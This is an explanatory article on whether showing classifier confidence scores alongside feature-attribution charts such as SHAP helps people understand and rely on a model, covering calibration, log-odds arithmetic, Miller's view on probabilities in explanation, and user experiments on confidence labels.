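# Whether showing confidence values beside feature-attribution charts helps people understand a classifier

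## What a confidence score and a feature-attribution chart each tell the user

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most classifiers compute a probability for each class to reach their answer, and software can show the user the probability of the chosen class as a confidence score. The software can also draw a feature-attribution chart, which shows how much each part of the input pushed the classifier towards or away from that answer. A doctor or a loan officer may see either display, or both, before deciding whether to follow the classifier.

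Researchers have run several experiments to test whether people who see these displays understand the classifier better or rely on it more wisely. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what each display shows. The two give different information, and a reader can work out one from the other only with some arithmetic, or not at all.

### From an input to an answer

Take a classifier that guesses from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It turns the person's age, education, weekly working hours and so on into a single raw score *z*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function then squeezes *z* into the range between 0 and 1:

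*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The result *p* is the predicted probability of the class "over $50,000", and 1 − *p* is the probability of the other class. Solving for *z* gives *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds, so statisticians call the raw score the log-odds. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, a score of 2 to 88% and a score of −2 to 12%. With more than two classes, each class has its own raw score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.

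The classifier still needs a rule to turn these numbers into an answer. With several classes it usually picks the one with the largest number, and with two it applies a threshold, normally 0.5. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page from the manual of a popular Python library, separates the statistical problem (what is the chance of rain?) from the decision (should I take an umbrella?). Doctors looking for tumours would rather accept false alarms than miss a cancer, so they may want the answer "cancer" at a probability far below 0.5. In an insurance example on the same page, the best threshold was around 0.02.

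The confidence score shown to the user is the predicted probability of the class the model chose. If the model chooses the most probable class, as is usual, the score cannot fall below 50% with two classes or a third with three. A lower decision threshold allows lower scores. For example, if the threshold for cancer is 0.1 and its predicted probability is 0.15, the display will show "15%" next to "cancer", which a user could easily mistake for a software fault.

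### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often it is right, which a sigmoid or softmax does not guarantee. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard example that of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To check a model, they sort its predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by bin size.

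Suppose the income classifier makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.075. A user can take the 60% scores at face value but should read the 90% scores as 75%. The screen doesn't show this difference, and the error is larger for the high-confidence predictions, which the user has less reason to check.

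Guo and colleagues found errors of this sort in the image classifiers of their day. A small five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while a far more accurate 110-layer network was heavily overconfident. For some years it was reasonable to assume that neural networks were overconfident, but that assumption is no longer reliable. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older and newer networks on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and found that the newer ones tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 0.038.

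Miscalibration can be simple to correct. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016 without changing any of its answers, but on badly corrupted images it left another of the newer networks worse calibrated than before. The ImageNet pattern also did not hold for four sets of medical images, where the type of network mattered more than its generation. Among simpler models, naive Bayes classifiers tend to push probabilities towards 0 or 1, while random forests rarely produce probabilities near either, according to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*. A user who knows only that "an AI" produced the 90% therefore cannot guess whether to adjust it up or down.

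Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can be useless for telling a safe answer from a doubtful one. If a quarter of the population earns over $50,000, a classifier that gives everyone a 25% chance of earning that much is perfectly calibrated. It always predicts "under" with 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time, but its score is the same for every person. To help users spot doubtful answers, the scores have to be lower where the model is more often wrong.

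The number labelled "confidence" is sometimes not a predicted probability. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined seven language models that output a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Ollama, the program that ran them, also returned a "confidence" field, which Delaunay worked out was the top probability, rescaled so that an even split between the classes gives 0. For three classes at 89.6%, 6.1% and 4.3%, the field was 0.844, and an earlier version of Ollama that used a different formula would have given 0.632, neither of which is the chance that the answer is right.

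### Feature attribution and the SHAP sum

A user can't tell from a confidence score of 91%, even a well-calibrated one, what about this person led to the answer. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how far it pushed the model towards or away from a class. Many methods find these scores by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changes; Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 that work this way. Software can delete a word from a sentence, but a person always has an age, so to remove age the method has to substitute something else, such as ages drawn from other people in the data.

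SHAP is the method that comes up most often in the experiments on attribution charts for tabular data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, which is the model's average output when none of the person's features are known. They then reveal the features one at a time and record how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order. Say that a degree and a professional job each raise the score by 2, and that having both adds nothing further. Whichever comes first gets 2 and the other gets 0. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each gets 1. These averages are Shapley values, which come from a part of game theory about dividing a payoff among players, and they always satisfy one equation:

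base value + sum of all the contributions = the model's output

Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive scores that satisfy this equation, are zero for missing features, and never fall when a change to the model makes their feature count for more.

For a classifier, the output in this equation is often the log-odds. The SHAP documentation page *waterfall plot* uses the census-income task to explain that the bars are in log-odds units, so a total below zero means a probability below 50%. Few people think in log-odds, but there is a good reason to prefer them. The sigmoid flattens near 0% and 100%, so large changes in the evidence barely change the probability. In an example from Delaunay, removing one of two overlapping clues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 98.9% to 94.3%.

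Here are two invented people in the income task. The base value is −1.1, which corresponds to 25%.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Married | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Education | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Age | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Weekly hours | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Occupation | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Total (log-odds) | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Predicted probability of "over $50,000" | 91% | 55% |

The classifier predicts "over $50,000" for both A and B. The longest bar in both charts is for the same feature and has the same length. But if the classifier is calibrated, predictions like A's are wrong about one time in eleven, while predictions like B's are wrong nearly half the time.

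A reader who has only the bars and the base value must add six signed numbers and put the total through the sigmoid to recover the confidence score. A waterfall plot shows the total, because its bars run end to end and finish there, but the reader must still convert B's total of 0.2 to 55%. In an experiment on an income task much like this one, people looked at the top bar and did not do the sum. A reader who has only the confidence score cannot recover the chart, because any number of different charts add up to 0.2.

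A bar of a given length is not worth a fixed number of percentage points, either. For B the other four contributions cancel out, so marriage accounts for the whole move from 25% to 55%. For A, marriage added last lifts the total from 1.0 to 2.3, or from 73% to 91%. That is 30 points in one case and 18 in the other, for the same +1.3. (Software that rescales its axis from chart to chart makes matters worse, as Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) found in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*.)

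The classifier would not necessarily give an unmarried B the 25% chance left after subtracting the marriage bar from B's chart. That bar shows an average over many orders and many stand-in values, and the equation holds exactly only for the input being explained. Delaunay compared the additive model behind a log-odds SHAP chart with the classifier's real outputs on sentences with words deleted. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the additive model explained only about a third of the variation in the median case. In an example from the SHAP documentation, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowered one person's predicted chance of a high income, and that person's chart could not show what a larger gain would have done. A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, gives a change to the input that would change the output.

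### LIME and saliency maps

LIME makes many altered copies of one input, each with some features switched off at random, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The bars in the chart show the linear model's coefficients. The chart looks much like a SHAP chart, but LIME's designers chose their weighting by rule of thumb, as Lundberg and Lee point out, so the bars need not add up to the classifier's output. Users therefore cannot calculate the confidence score from a LIME chart and need the display to print it separately.

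A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels. Many methods use gradients, which measure how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the score drops. With some gradient methods, the pixel values add up to the difference between the class score for the image and the score for a reference image, such as a black one, but a user can't add up thousands of colours by eye. If the software colours the strongest pixel of every image the same deep red, an image classified with 55% confidence can get as vivid a map as one classified with 91% confidence.

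The choice of attribution method matters, even though the charts look similar. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that all of them rely on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An experiment with SHAP charts is therefore weak evidence about LIME charts and even weaker evidence about heat maps.

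### What the experiments measure

Researchers also differ in what they count as help. Subjective understanding is how well people say they understand the model, which they usually rate on a five- or seven-point scale. Objective understanding is how well people answer questions about the model that have right answers, such as which feature counted most. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, also includes simulation tests as a measure of objective understanding. In these tests, people predict the model's output for a new input or for an old input with something changed.

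The two displays should help users answer different questions. B's chart lets a user name the feature that counted most, which the 55% confidence score does not, but the score lets the user see at once that B's case deserves a second look.

Reliance is how far a person's final answer follows the model's. A common way to measure it is to have people answer first, then show them the model's answer and let them revise. The switch percentage is the share of disagreements in which people change their answer to the model's. More reliance is not always better. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another survey, distinguishes over-reliance (following the model when it is wrong) from under-reliance (ignoring it when it is right).

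The accuracy of the final decision is another separate outcome. Suppose a person working alone gets 14 of 20 cases right and a classifier gets 16 right. They disagree on six cases, and the classifier is right in four of those. Without a chart, the person never switches to the classifier's answer. With a chart, the person switches in four of the six cases, twice to a right answer and twice to a wrong one. The switch percentage rises from 0 to 67%, but the final score is still 14. Had the person switched only in the four cases where the classifier was right, the score would have been 18, higher than either achieved alone. A confidence score could help the person do this if it were lower in the two cases where the classifier was wrong.

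Trust ratings, in which people say how much they trust the system, are easy to collect but can be misleading. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether the fat content of 24 plates of food was above a given level, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on six of them. The AI explained its answers with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or pictures of similar plates, not with attribution charts. People caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists.

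In a separate simulation test with the same plates, where participants had to predict the AI's answer, they instead favoured the similar plates. A further weakness of that test was that it gave participants the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always repeated the true answer would have predicted the AI correctly on 18 of the 24 plates.

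## Miller's argument that probabilities do not make an explanation good

People who design explanations for AI systems have mostly relied on their own idea of a good explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) argued that they should start from what philosophers and psychologists have learned about how people explain things to each other. His survey of more than 250 publications, which appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, had four main findings. The first three are that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, that they pick out one or two causes from many, and that explaining is a kind of conversation that depends on what the listener already knows. The fourth is that "probabilities probably don't matter", and if that is right, a confidence score should do little to explain a prediction.

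Miller qualified this in the same passage, writing that truth and likelihood are important in explanation and that "probabilities really do matter". He argued that mentioning a probability is less effective than mentioning a cause, and that the most likely explanation isn't always the best one for the person who asked. Liao and Varshney (2021) put the finding more bluntly in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, where they call explaining with probabilities or statistics "often ineffective and unsatisfying".

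Miller's argument combines two claims. One is about explanations that contain a probability, such as "because most people with this profile default on their loans". The other is about whether people choosing between rival explanations prefer the most probable one.

### Giving a probability as the explanation

Miller borrows an example from the AI researchers John and Susan Josephson. Someone draws a ball from a bag of red balls and asks why the ball is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is true, and it made drawing a red ball certain, but it doesn't explain how this ball came to be red, as "Because someone painted it" would. The same fact about the bag is a good explanation of why a red ball came out of it, because the contents of the bag caused that.

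Miller adds his own example, in which a student asks why she got only 50% on an exam and the teacher says that most students scored around 50%. This won't satisfy her. Hearing why most students did badly would help, and hearing what went wrong in her own answers would help more. Miller concludes that a statistical generalisation explains an event only when the generalisation has a cause and the listener hears what it is.

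These are thought experiments, but there is some experimental support. In *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015) had 237 people read short reports of invented studies, such as one on coffee and high blood pressure. The statistics were striking in some reports (48% of coffee drinkers had high blood pressure, against 13% of other people) and weak in others (25% against 22%). People rated each hypothesis on a seven-point scale for how well it explained the results and for three related qualities. Believable hypotheses averaged 5.08 with striking statistics and 5.03 with weak ones. Changing "is associated with" to "causes" raised the average from 4.74 to 5.32.

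In their second experiment, they told 671 students about two urns, for example one with two-thirds white balls and one with only white balls. Someone had picked an urn and drawn a ball from it, and the students rated how well the choice of a particular urn explained the ball's colour. Unlike in the first experiment, the ratings depended strongly on the statistics. There were only two possible explanations, and no hidden mechanism for the students to consider.

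A classifier's prediction is more like the urns than the coffee, since it concerns a single case and a short list of possible answers. But the ratings in the urn experiment followed how strongly each urn predicted the ball that came out, which could differ from how probable that urn was after the draw. A confidence score is the second kind of probability, so even that experiment gives little reason to think it would work as an explanation.

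Some philosophers of science accept statistical explanations. Colombo and colleagues mention Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon. Salmon thought that a scientific explanation needs both statistical relationships and causal processes. Miller limits his claim to everyday explanations of particular events, and reports that most researchers have given up purely statistical accounts of these.

### Choosing the most probable explanation

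AI researchers have often ranked explanations by probability. Chajewska (2013) writes in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* that work on Bayesian networks, which link causes and effects by probabilities, concentrated on how probable an explanation is given what someone has observed. Miller objects that people don't rank explanations this way.

One of Miller's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. "Because of faulty seals" sounds like a good explanation, and "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere" sounds like a bad one. Yet the oxygen was certainly present and necessary, while the seals (in Miller's telling) were only a likely cause. Miller takes the reason from the psychologist Denis Hilton. *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (Hilton, 1991) sets out his theory that speakers don't mention what the listener already takes for granted,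 and that an explanation has to pick out what differs from some contrasting case. Oxygen was also present when other shuttles launched without exploding, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Cheng and Novick (1991) proposed a rival account, in which people identify a cause by comparing how probable the effect is with and without it. In the shuttle example, a faulty seal makes an explosion much more probable, but oxygen is present at every launch, so people cannot compare launches with and without it. If Cheng and Novick are right, people use probabilities to find the cause even though they never mention them when they explain it. On both accounts, though, being sure that a factor was present does not make it a good explanation.

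Miller also cites the psychologist John McClure, who found that people judge explanations less by their probability than by whether they are useful and relevant. This finding does not show whether people prefer the more probable of two equally relevant explanations.

Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall seemed to have tested this with a patient called Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. One explanation is that she has stopped exercising, has mononucleosis (glandular fever) and has a stomach virus, and the other is that she is pregnant. People preferred pregnancy, which is simpler because it needs one cause instead of three. But Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that they may have preferred it because it was more probable. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how probable each cause was, and their estimates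 for the three separate causes, multiplied together, were lower than their estimate for pregnancy.

To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo invented a planet with 750 aliens, so that nobody had prior knowledge of the diseases. An alien named Treda has two symptoms. One disease causes both, and two other diseases cause one each. Participants chose the explanation they found most satisfying. In some versions, Lombrozo told them how many aliens had each disease, with numbers that made having the two separate diseases more probable than having the single one.

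| What participants knew | Odds of the single disease against the pair | Chose the single disease |
|---|---|---|
| No frequencies | not given | 96% |
| How common each disease was | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| How common each disease was | 9 to 10 | 89% |
| How common each disease was | 2 to 3 | 61% |
| How common each disease was | 1 to 2 | 67% |
| How common each disease was | 1 to 10 | 39% |
| How common each disease and each pair was | 2 to 3 | 17% |

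In the version with odds of 1 to 10, 50 aliens had the single disease, 610 had one of the other two diseases, and 620 had the other. If those two diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens have both. Over a third of participants still preferred the single disease. Each version that gave frequencies for single diseases had only 18 participants, so small differences between those rows mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Lombrozo calculated that people adjusted to the frequencies about as much as they should, but began as if the single disease were four times as likely as the pair.

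This preference also affected what people remembered. In another experiment, participants watched screens of sick and healthy aliens instead of reading totals. At odds of 1 to 2, those who chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair of diseases estimated 8%, close to the true figure of about 7%.

For the last row of the table, Lombrozo did the multiplication for participants and told them that about 73 aliens had both diseases, against 50 with the single disease. The share choosing the single disease fell from 61% to 17%. A comparison group did not get the combined figure but had to choose the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. In this group, 46% still chose the single disease, so a hint that the experiment was about probability does not account for most of the drop.

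Miller reports that the effect shrank when people saw the combined probability, but he still writes of people's bias to discount probability. Lombrozo's results support a narrower claim, that people neglect probabilities they have to work out themselves but mostly follow those they are given. A confidence score is the second kind, because the software has already calculated it.

Preferring simple explanations may not conflict with preferring probable ones. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider whether people use simplicity as a clue to probability when they are unsure of the numbers. Having one disease is usually more likely than having two, because diseases are rare. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults in which the preference for simplicity was strongest when one cause competed with two to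 explain two independent effects. It was weaker when the two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and in another arrangement people preferred the complex explanation. Cheryl's separate symptoms are close to the arrangement that most favours simplicity.

### The patient in Miller's slides

Miller (2021), in *Explainable AI*, the slides for a talk, gives a version of Cheryl's case with numbers. A doctor infers these likely causes:

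| Cause | Symptoms it explains | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped exercising | Weight gain | 80% |
| Mononucleosis | Fatigue | 50% |
| Stomach virus | Nausea | 50% |
| Pregnancy | All three | 15% |

The next question on the slide is which explanation is best, the three causes together or pregnancy. If the three causes are independent, the probability of all of them is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%, which is higher than the 15% for pregnancy. The slides don't include people's answers, but Lombrozo's results suggest that most would choose pregnancy. The odds of pregnancy against the three causes are 3 to 4. If people initially favour the simpler explanation by a factor of four, they will act as if the odds were 3 to 1. If the doctor added that the three causes together had a 20% chance, many would probably switch.

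The 20% assumes that the causes are independent, which is doubtful here because someone exhausted by mononucleosis may well stop exercising. Without that assumption, the chance of having all three could be anything from 0 to 50% on the slide's figures. If the mononucleosis did lead her to stop exercising, the longer explanation would also become simpler in one sense. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes counting every cause in an explanation from counting only the root causes, and it would then have two root causes instead of three.

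It also matters whether these probabilities apply before or after the doctor hears the symptoms. Suppose they are rates among all the doctor's patients, the causes are independent and always produce the symptoms, and nothing else produces them. Out of 100 patients, 15 are pregnant and 20 have all three separate causes, including 3 who are also pregnant. Of the 32 patients with all three symptoms, 17 are not pregnant, so a doctor who chose pregnancy because it was the more satisfying explanation would be wrong slightly more often than right. Pregnancy might still be the first thing to check, since one cheap test can show whether the patient is pregnant.

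### What follows for a label such as "87% confident"

Suppose the income classifier predicts that someone earns over $50,000, and the display adds "87% confident". The number doesn't explain why the classifier chose that answer for this person, because even if the classifier is calibrated, 87% is a generalisation about many people, like the teacher's remark that most students scored around 50%.

The number does explain why the software displayed that label and not the other, because the predicted probability was above the threshold. In the same way, the fact that a bag holds only red balls explains why a red ball came out. Sometimes the user needs this explanation. Someone puzzled by "15%" next to "cancer" needs to know that the threshold is low, and a list of the patient's symptoms wouldn't help.

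A confidence value can also indicate how reliable a prediction is, and Miller's argument does not count against this use. People can sensibly take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 87% without knowing what is causing the rain. Suppose a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at 87% confidence and 100 at 55%. About 13 of the first hundred and 45 of the second will be wrong. A reviewer with time to check 100 cases would find about 29 errors by picking cases at random and about 45 by checking the 55% predictions, without having to understand why their scores are low.

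The experiments with Cheryl and Treda can't show whether real users take advantage of this, because their participants chose between explanations rather than deciding whether to follow an adviser that is sometimes wrong.

Using people's preferences as the standard is also a problem, because people can prefer an explanation that leaves them worse informed. Miller suggests that if the goal is to build trust, a system should treat simplicity, generality and fit with prior beliefs as criteria "beside or even above likelihood". But the simpler explanation may be false, and in Lombrozo's experiment the people who chose it when it was improbable also ended up with worse estimates. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, people similarly preferred the explanations that helped them less in catching the AI's errors.

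When the classes are diagnoses, each one is a possible explanation of the symptoms, so choosing an answer also means choosing an explanation. A doctor may then favour a simple diagnosis over a more probable combination of diagnoses. Lombrozo's last experiment suggests showing the probability of the whole combination, so the doctor doesn't have to multiply the separate probabilities.

### Whether an attribution chart supplies the cause

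An attribution chart is meant to show causes, which a confidence score doesn't, but Miller distinguishes causal attribution from causal explanation. Attribution means finding the causes and displaying them, while explanation also requires someone to choose the causes that matter to the listener and communicate them. A user might build an explanation from a display of causes, but Miller doesn't think lay users can be expected to do so for most AI models, however the display looks. He also thinks attribution is often the easy part, because the causes are already in the model.

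In the income example, someone who asks why person A scored higher than person B learns nothing from the marriage bar, the longest in both charts, because it is the same for both. Subtracting one chart from the other shows that age and weekly hours account for 0.7 each, education for 0.5 and occupation for 0.2, which together make up the gap of 2.1. Miller makes the same point with a program that identifies arthropods. Having six legs can't explain why the program labelled an image a fly rather than a beetle, since beetles have six legs too, but having five eyes instead of two can. A SHAP chart always compares the person's output with the average output, and the user may have a different comparison in mind.

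A shorter chart would be closer to how people explain things, since they usually mention only one or two causes. But keeping only the longest bars is risky. B's two longest bars both point towards a high income, so a chart with only those would hide the two that point the other way and make a doubtful prediction look more certain than it is.

The bars also explain the classifier, not the person's income. If marriage raises the score, presumably married people in the training data more often earned over $50,000. This statistical generalisation is a poor explanation of why A earns well, but a good explanation of the classifier's behaviour, because the pattern in the data caused the classifier to work this way. In an imaginary dialogue in Miller's survey, a user asks the arthropod program how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its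 training set had the label "spider". So a chart, unlike a confidence score, does supply causes of the output, but the user still has to work out which of them answer the question.

### Miller's later position

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, lists the same four findings but phrases the one about probabilities as "explanations are causal". He mainly criticizes the practice of recommending an answer at all. He compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which they preferred, only three chose Bluster. A classifier that shows a label with a chart to justify it is like Bluster. Miller calls the Prudence-like alternative evaluative AI.

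Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, with seven possible diagnoses. The tool highlights three likely diagnoses instead of naming the most probable one. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, and sees the evidence for and against it. The lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it.

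Miller suggests that the tool could still use probabilities to decide which diagnoses to highlight, while "perhaps withholding the probabilities themselves". He worries that a doctor who sees a probability for every option may fixate on the top one, as people do with recommendations. But in the same list of suggestions, he recommends showing how uncertain the tool is so that users can be sceptical when they should be, and he cites an experiment with confidence scores in support. This is close to the distinction between a reason and a sign of reliability, though Miller doesn't state it explicitly. A single number such as 87% could both warn users and make them fixate on the top diagnosis. Miller has also co-authored experiments on explaining the confidence score.

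Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too. Weighing evidence also takes more effort, and he expects many people to dislike it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, makes a similar point about effort. It presents evaluative AI as better suited to fields such as medicine and law, where experts are accountable for the decision and have time to explore the options.

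Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. They measured the evidence using weight of evidence, which is calculated from probabilities. It is usually the logarithm of how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If bleeding were twice as common in basal cell carcinomas as in other lesions, its weight of evidence for that diagnosis would be ln 2, or about 0.7. The units are log-odds, as in many SHAP charts.

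People made more accurate decisions with this approach than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and they relied less on the AI. They were also slightly more likely than people who saw a recommendation to ignore the AI when it was right. The experiment compared whole ways of presenting advice, so its results don't isolate the effect of showing or hiding a probability.

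## How people read a confidence score shown on its own

How much people rely on a confidence score doesn't show how well they understand it. Someone may know that 80% should mean four right answers in five and still go with their own hunch. Someone else may think 80% means that the classifier checked most of the facts, and accept every answer that scores at least that high. Most experiments measure only reliance. Fewer researchers have asked people what they think the number means, and the best-known study of that kind is about rain forecasts.

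### Following a high or low label

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond to misleading confidence labels. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which made it more accurate than people in a pilot study, who solved about 26% by themselves.

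Fregosi and colleagues call eight of the puzzles calibrated because the label showed high confidence when the advice was right or low confidence when it was wrong. They call seven miscalibrated because the reverse was true. The remaining five had medium confidence. The researchers didn't tell participants which puzzles were which.

| | Label matched (8 puzzles) | Label misled (7 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
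| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Perceived usefulness (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Appropriate reliance is roughly the share of cases in which people followed right advice or resisted wrong advice. Automation bias is the ratio of wrong to right final answers among people who started with the right answer and then got wrong advice. Conservatism bias is the same ratio for people who started with the wrong answer and then got right advice. A ratio above 1 means that wrong final answers were more common, so most people who started wrong rejected right advice when it came with a low-confidence label.

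Automation bias was 0.46 for all high-confidence advice and 0.14 for all low-confidence advice. These figures must match those in the table, because the wrong advice in the "misled" column is exactly the wrong advice with a high-confidence label. The experiment shows that people rely on high-confidence labels and discount low-confidence ones, which helps when the labels are right. It doesn't show that they respond to calibration itself. A classifier that is calibrated in the usual sense also gets some of its high-confidence answers wrong, so its users would see both puzzles where the label helps and puzzles where it misleads.

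The label affected perceived usefulness far more than the match did. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Fregosi and colleagues interpret the smaller gap in the table as a hint that people sensed when a label was inaccurate. But a somewhat larger share of high-confidence labels among the eight matching puzzles could alone produce a gap of that size. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may partly explain any of these results.

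A high score can also make people surer of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who got an AI's advice with no explanation rated their self-confidence at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's displayed certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low.

### Whether people notice a miscalibrated score

People could protect themselves from miscalibrated confidence scores if they noticed the miscalibration. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone get this right about 65% of the time. A simulated AI then gave its own answer with a confidence percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

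After ten practice photos without feedback, participants said whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 12 of the 42 people shown low scores and 11 of the 42 shown high scores answered correctly, slightly fewer than the 14 in each group expected from guessing. Most thought the scores were about right, an understandable mistake because they could check the AI only against their own guesses.

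In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people before the practice whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on each practice photo and a total at the end. This time about three-quarters of the people with miscalibrated scores identified the problem. Being told beforehand probably helped them more than the feedback did, because an AI that is right 80% of the time would still get seven or fewer photos out of ten right about a third of the time.

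Both groups then worked through 30 more photos without feedback:

| Average score shown | Advice adopted, not told | Accuracy gain, not told | Advice adopted, told | Accuracy gain, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Telling people that the AI was overconfident or underconfident barely changed how much its advice helped them. Those with the overconfident AI adopted much less of its advice, but they rejected more right answers along with the wrong ones. Those with the underconfident AI should have relied on it more, but they did not do so significantly. Trust in the AI's predictions fell in both groups even though the AI was as accurate as before, so people seem to have taken the faulty score as a sign that the answers were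 faulty too.

Participants needed to add or subtract ten points to correct the score properly, but nobody told them this, so these results don't show that people are unable to correct a score. The statement about the overconfident AI gave an example with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap twice as large as the real one. Software can correct the number before displaying it, and Li and colleagues also think better calibration is the fundamental solution.

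### After a few confidently wrong answers

Users of a real system often find out later whether it was right. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) reproduced this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had invented premises because some people had looked up the answers to real trivia questions.

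Each person played 60 rounds. One group saw ordinary scores throughout. Another had ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary rounds. The first group bet about 7 cents on average and made correct judgements 89% of the time, while the second bet about 5 cents and was correct 78% of the time. A third group saw five right answers with very low scores instead, and its bets fell less. After those five rounds, people in the second group earned 4.0 cents a round and those in the third earned 4.2, compared with 5.2 in the first.

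The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. This table includes winnings only from round 19 onward, when the rounds with those answers were over for everyone.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgements up to round 40 | Correct judgements after round 40 | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
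| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

A single confidently wrong answer had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five such answers, people's judgements eventually became almost as good as the control group's, but their bets stayed low. They were betting on their own judgement and could have bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong, so the low bets suggest that they no longer felt able to read the score. When only the maths questions or only the trivia questions had confidently wrong answers, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and also by 0.53 cents on the other. The game took under seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether people recover over days or weeks.

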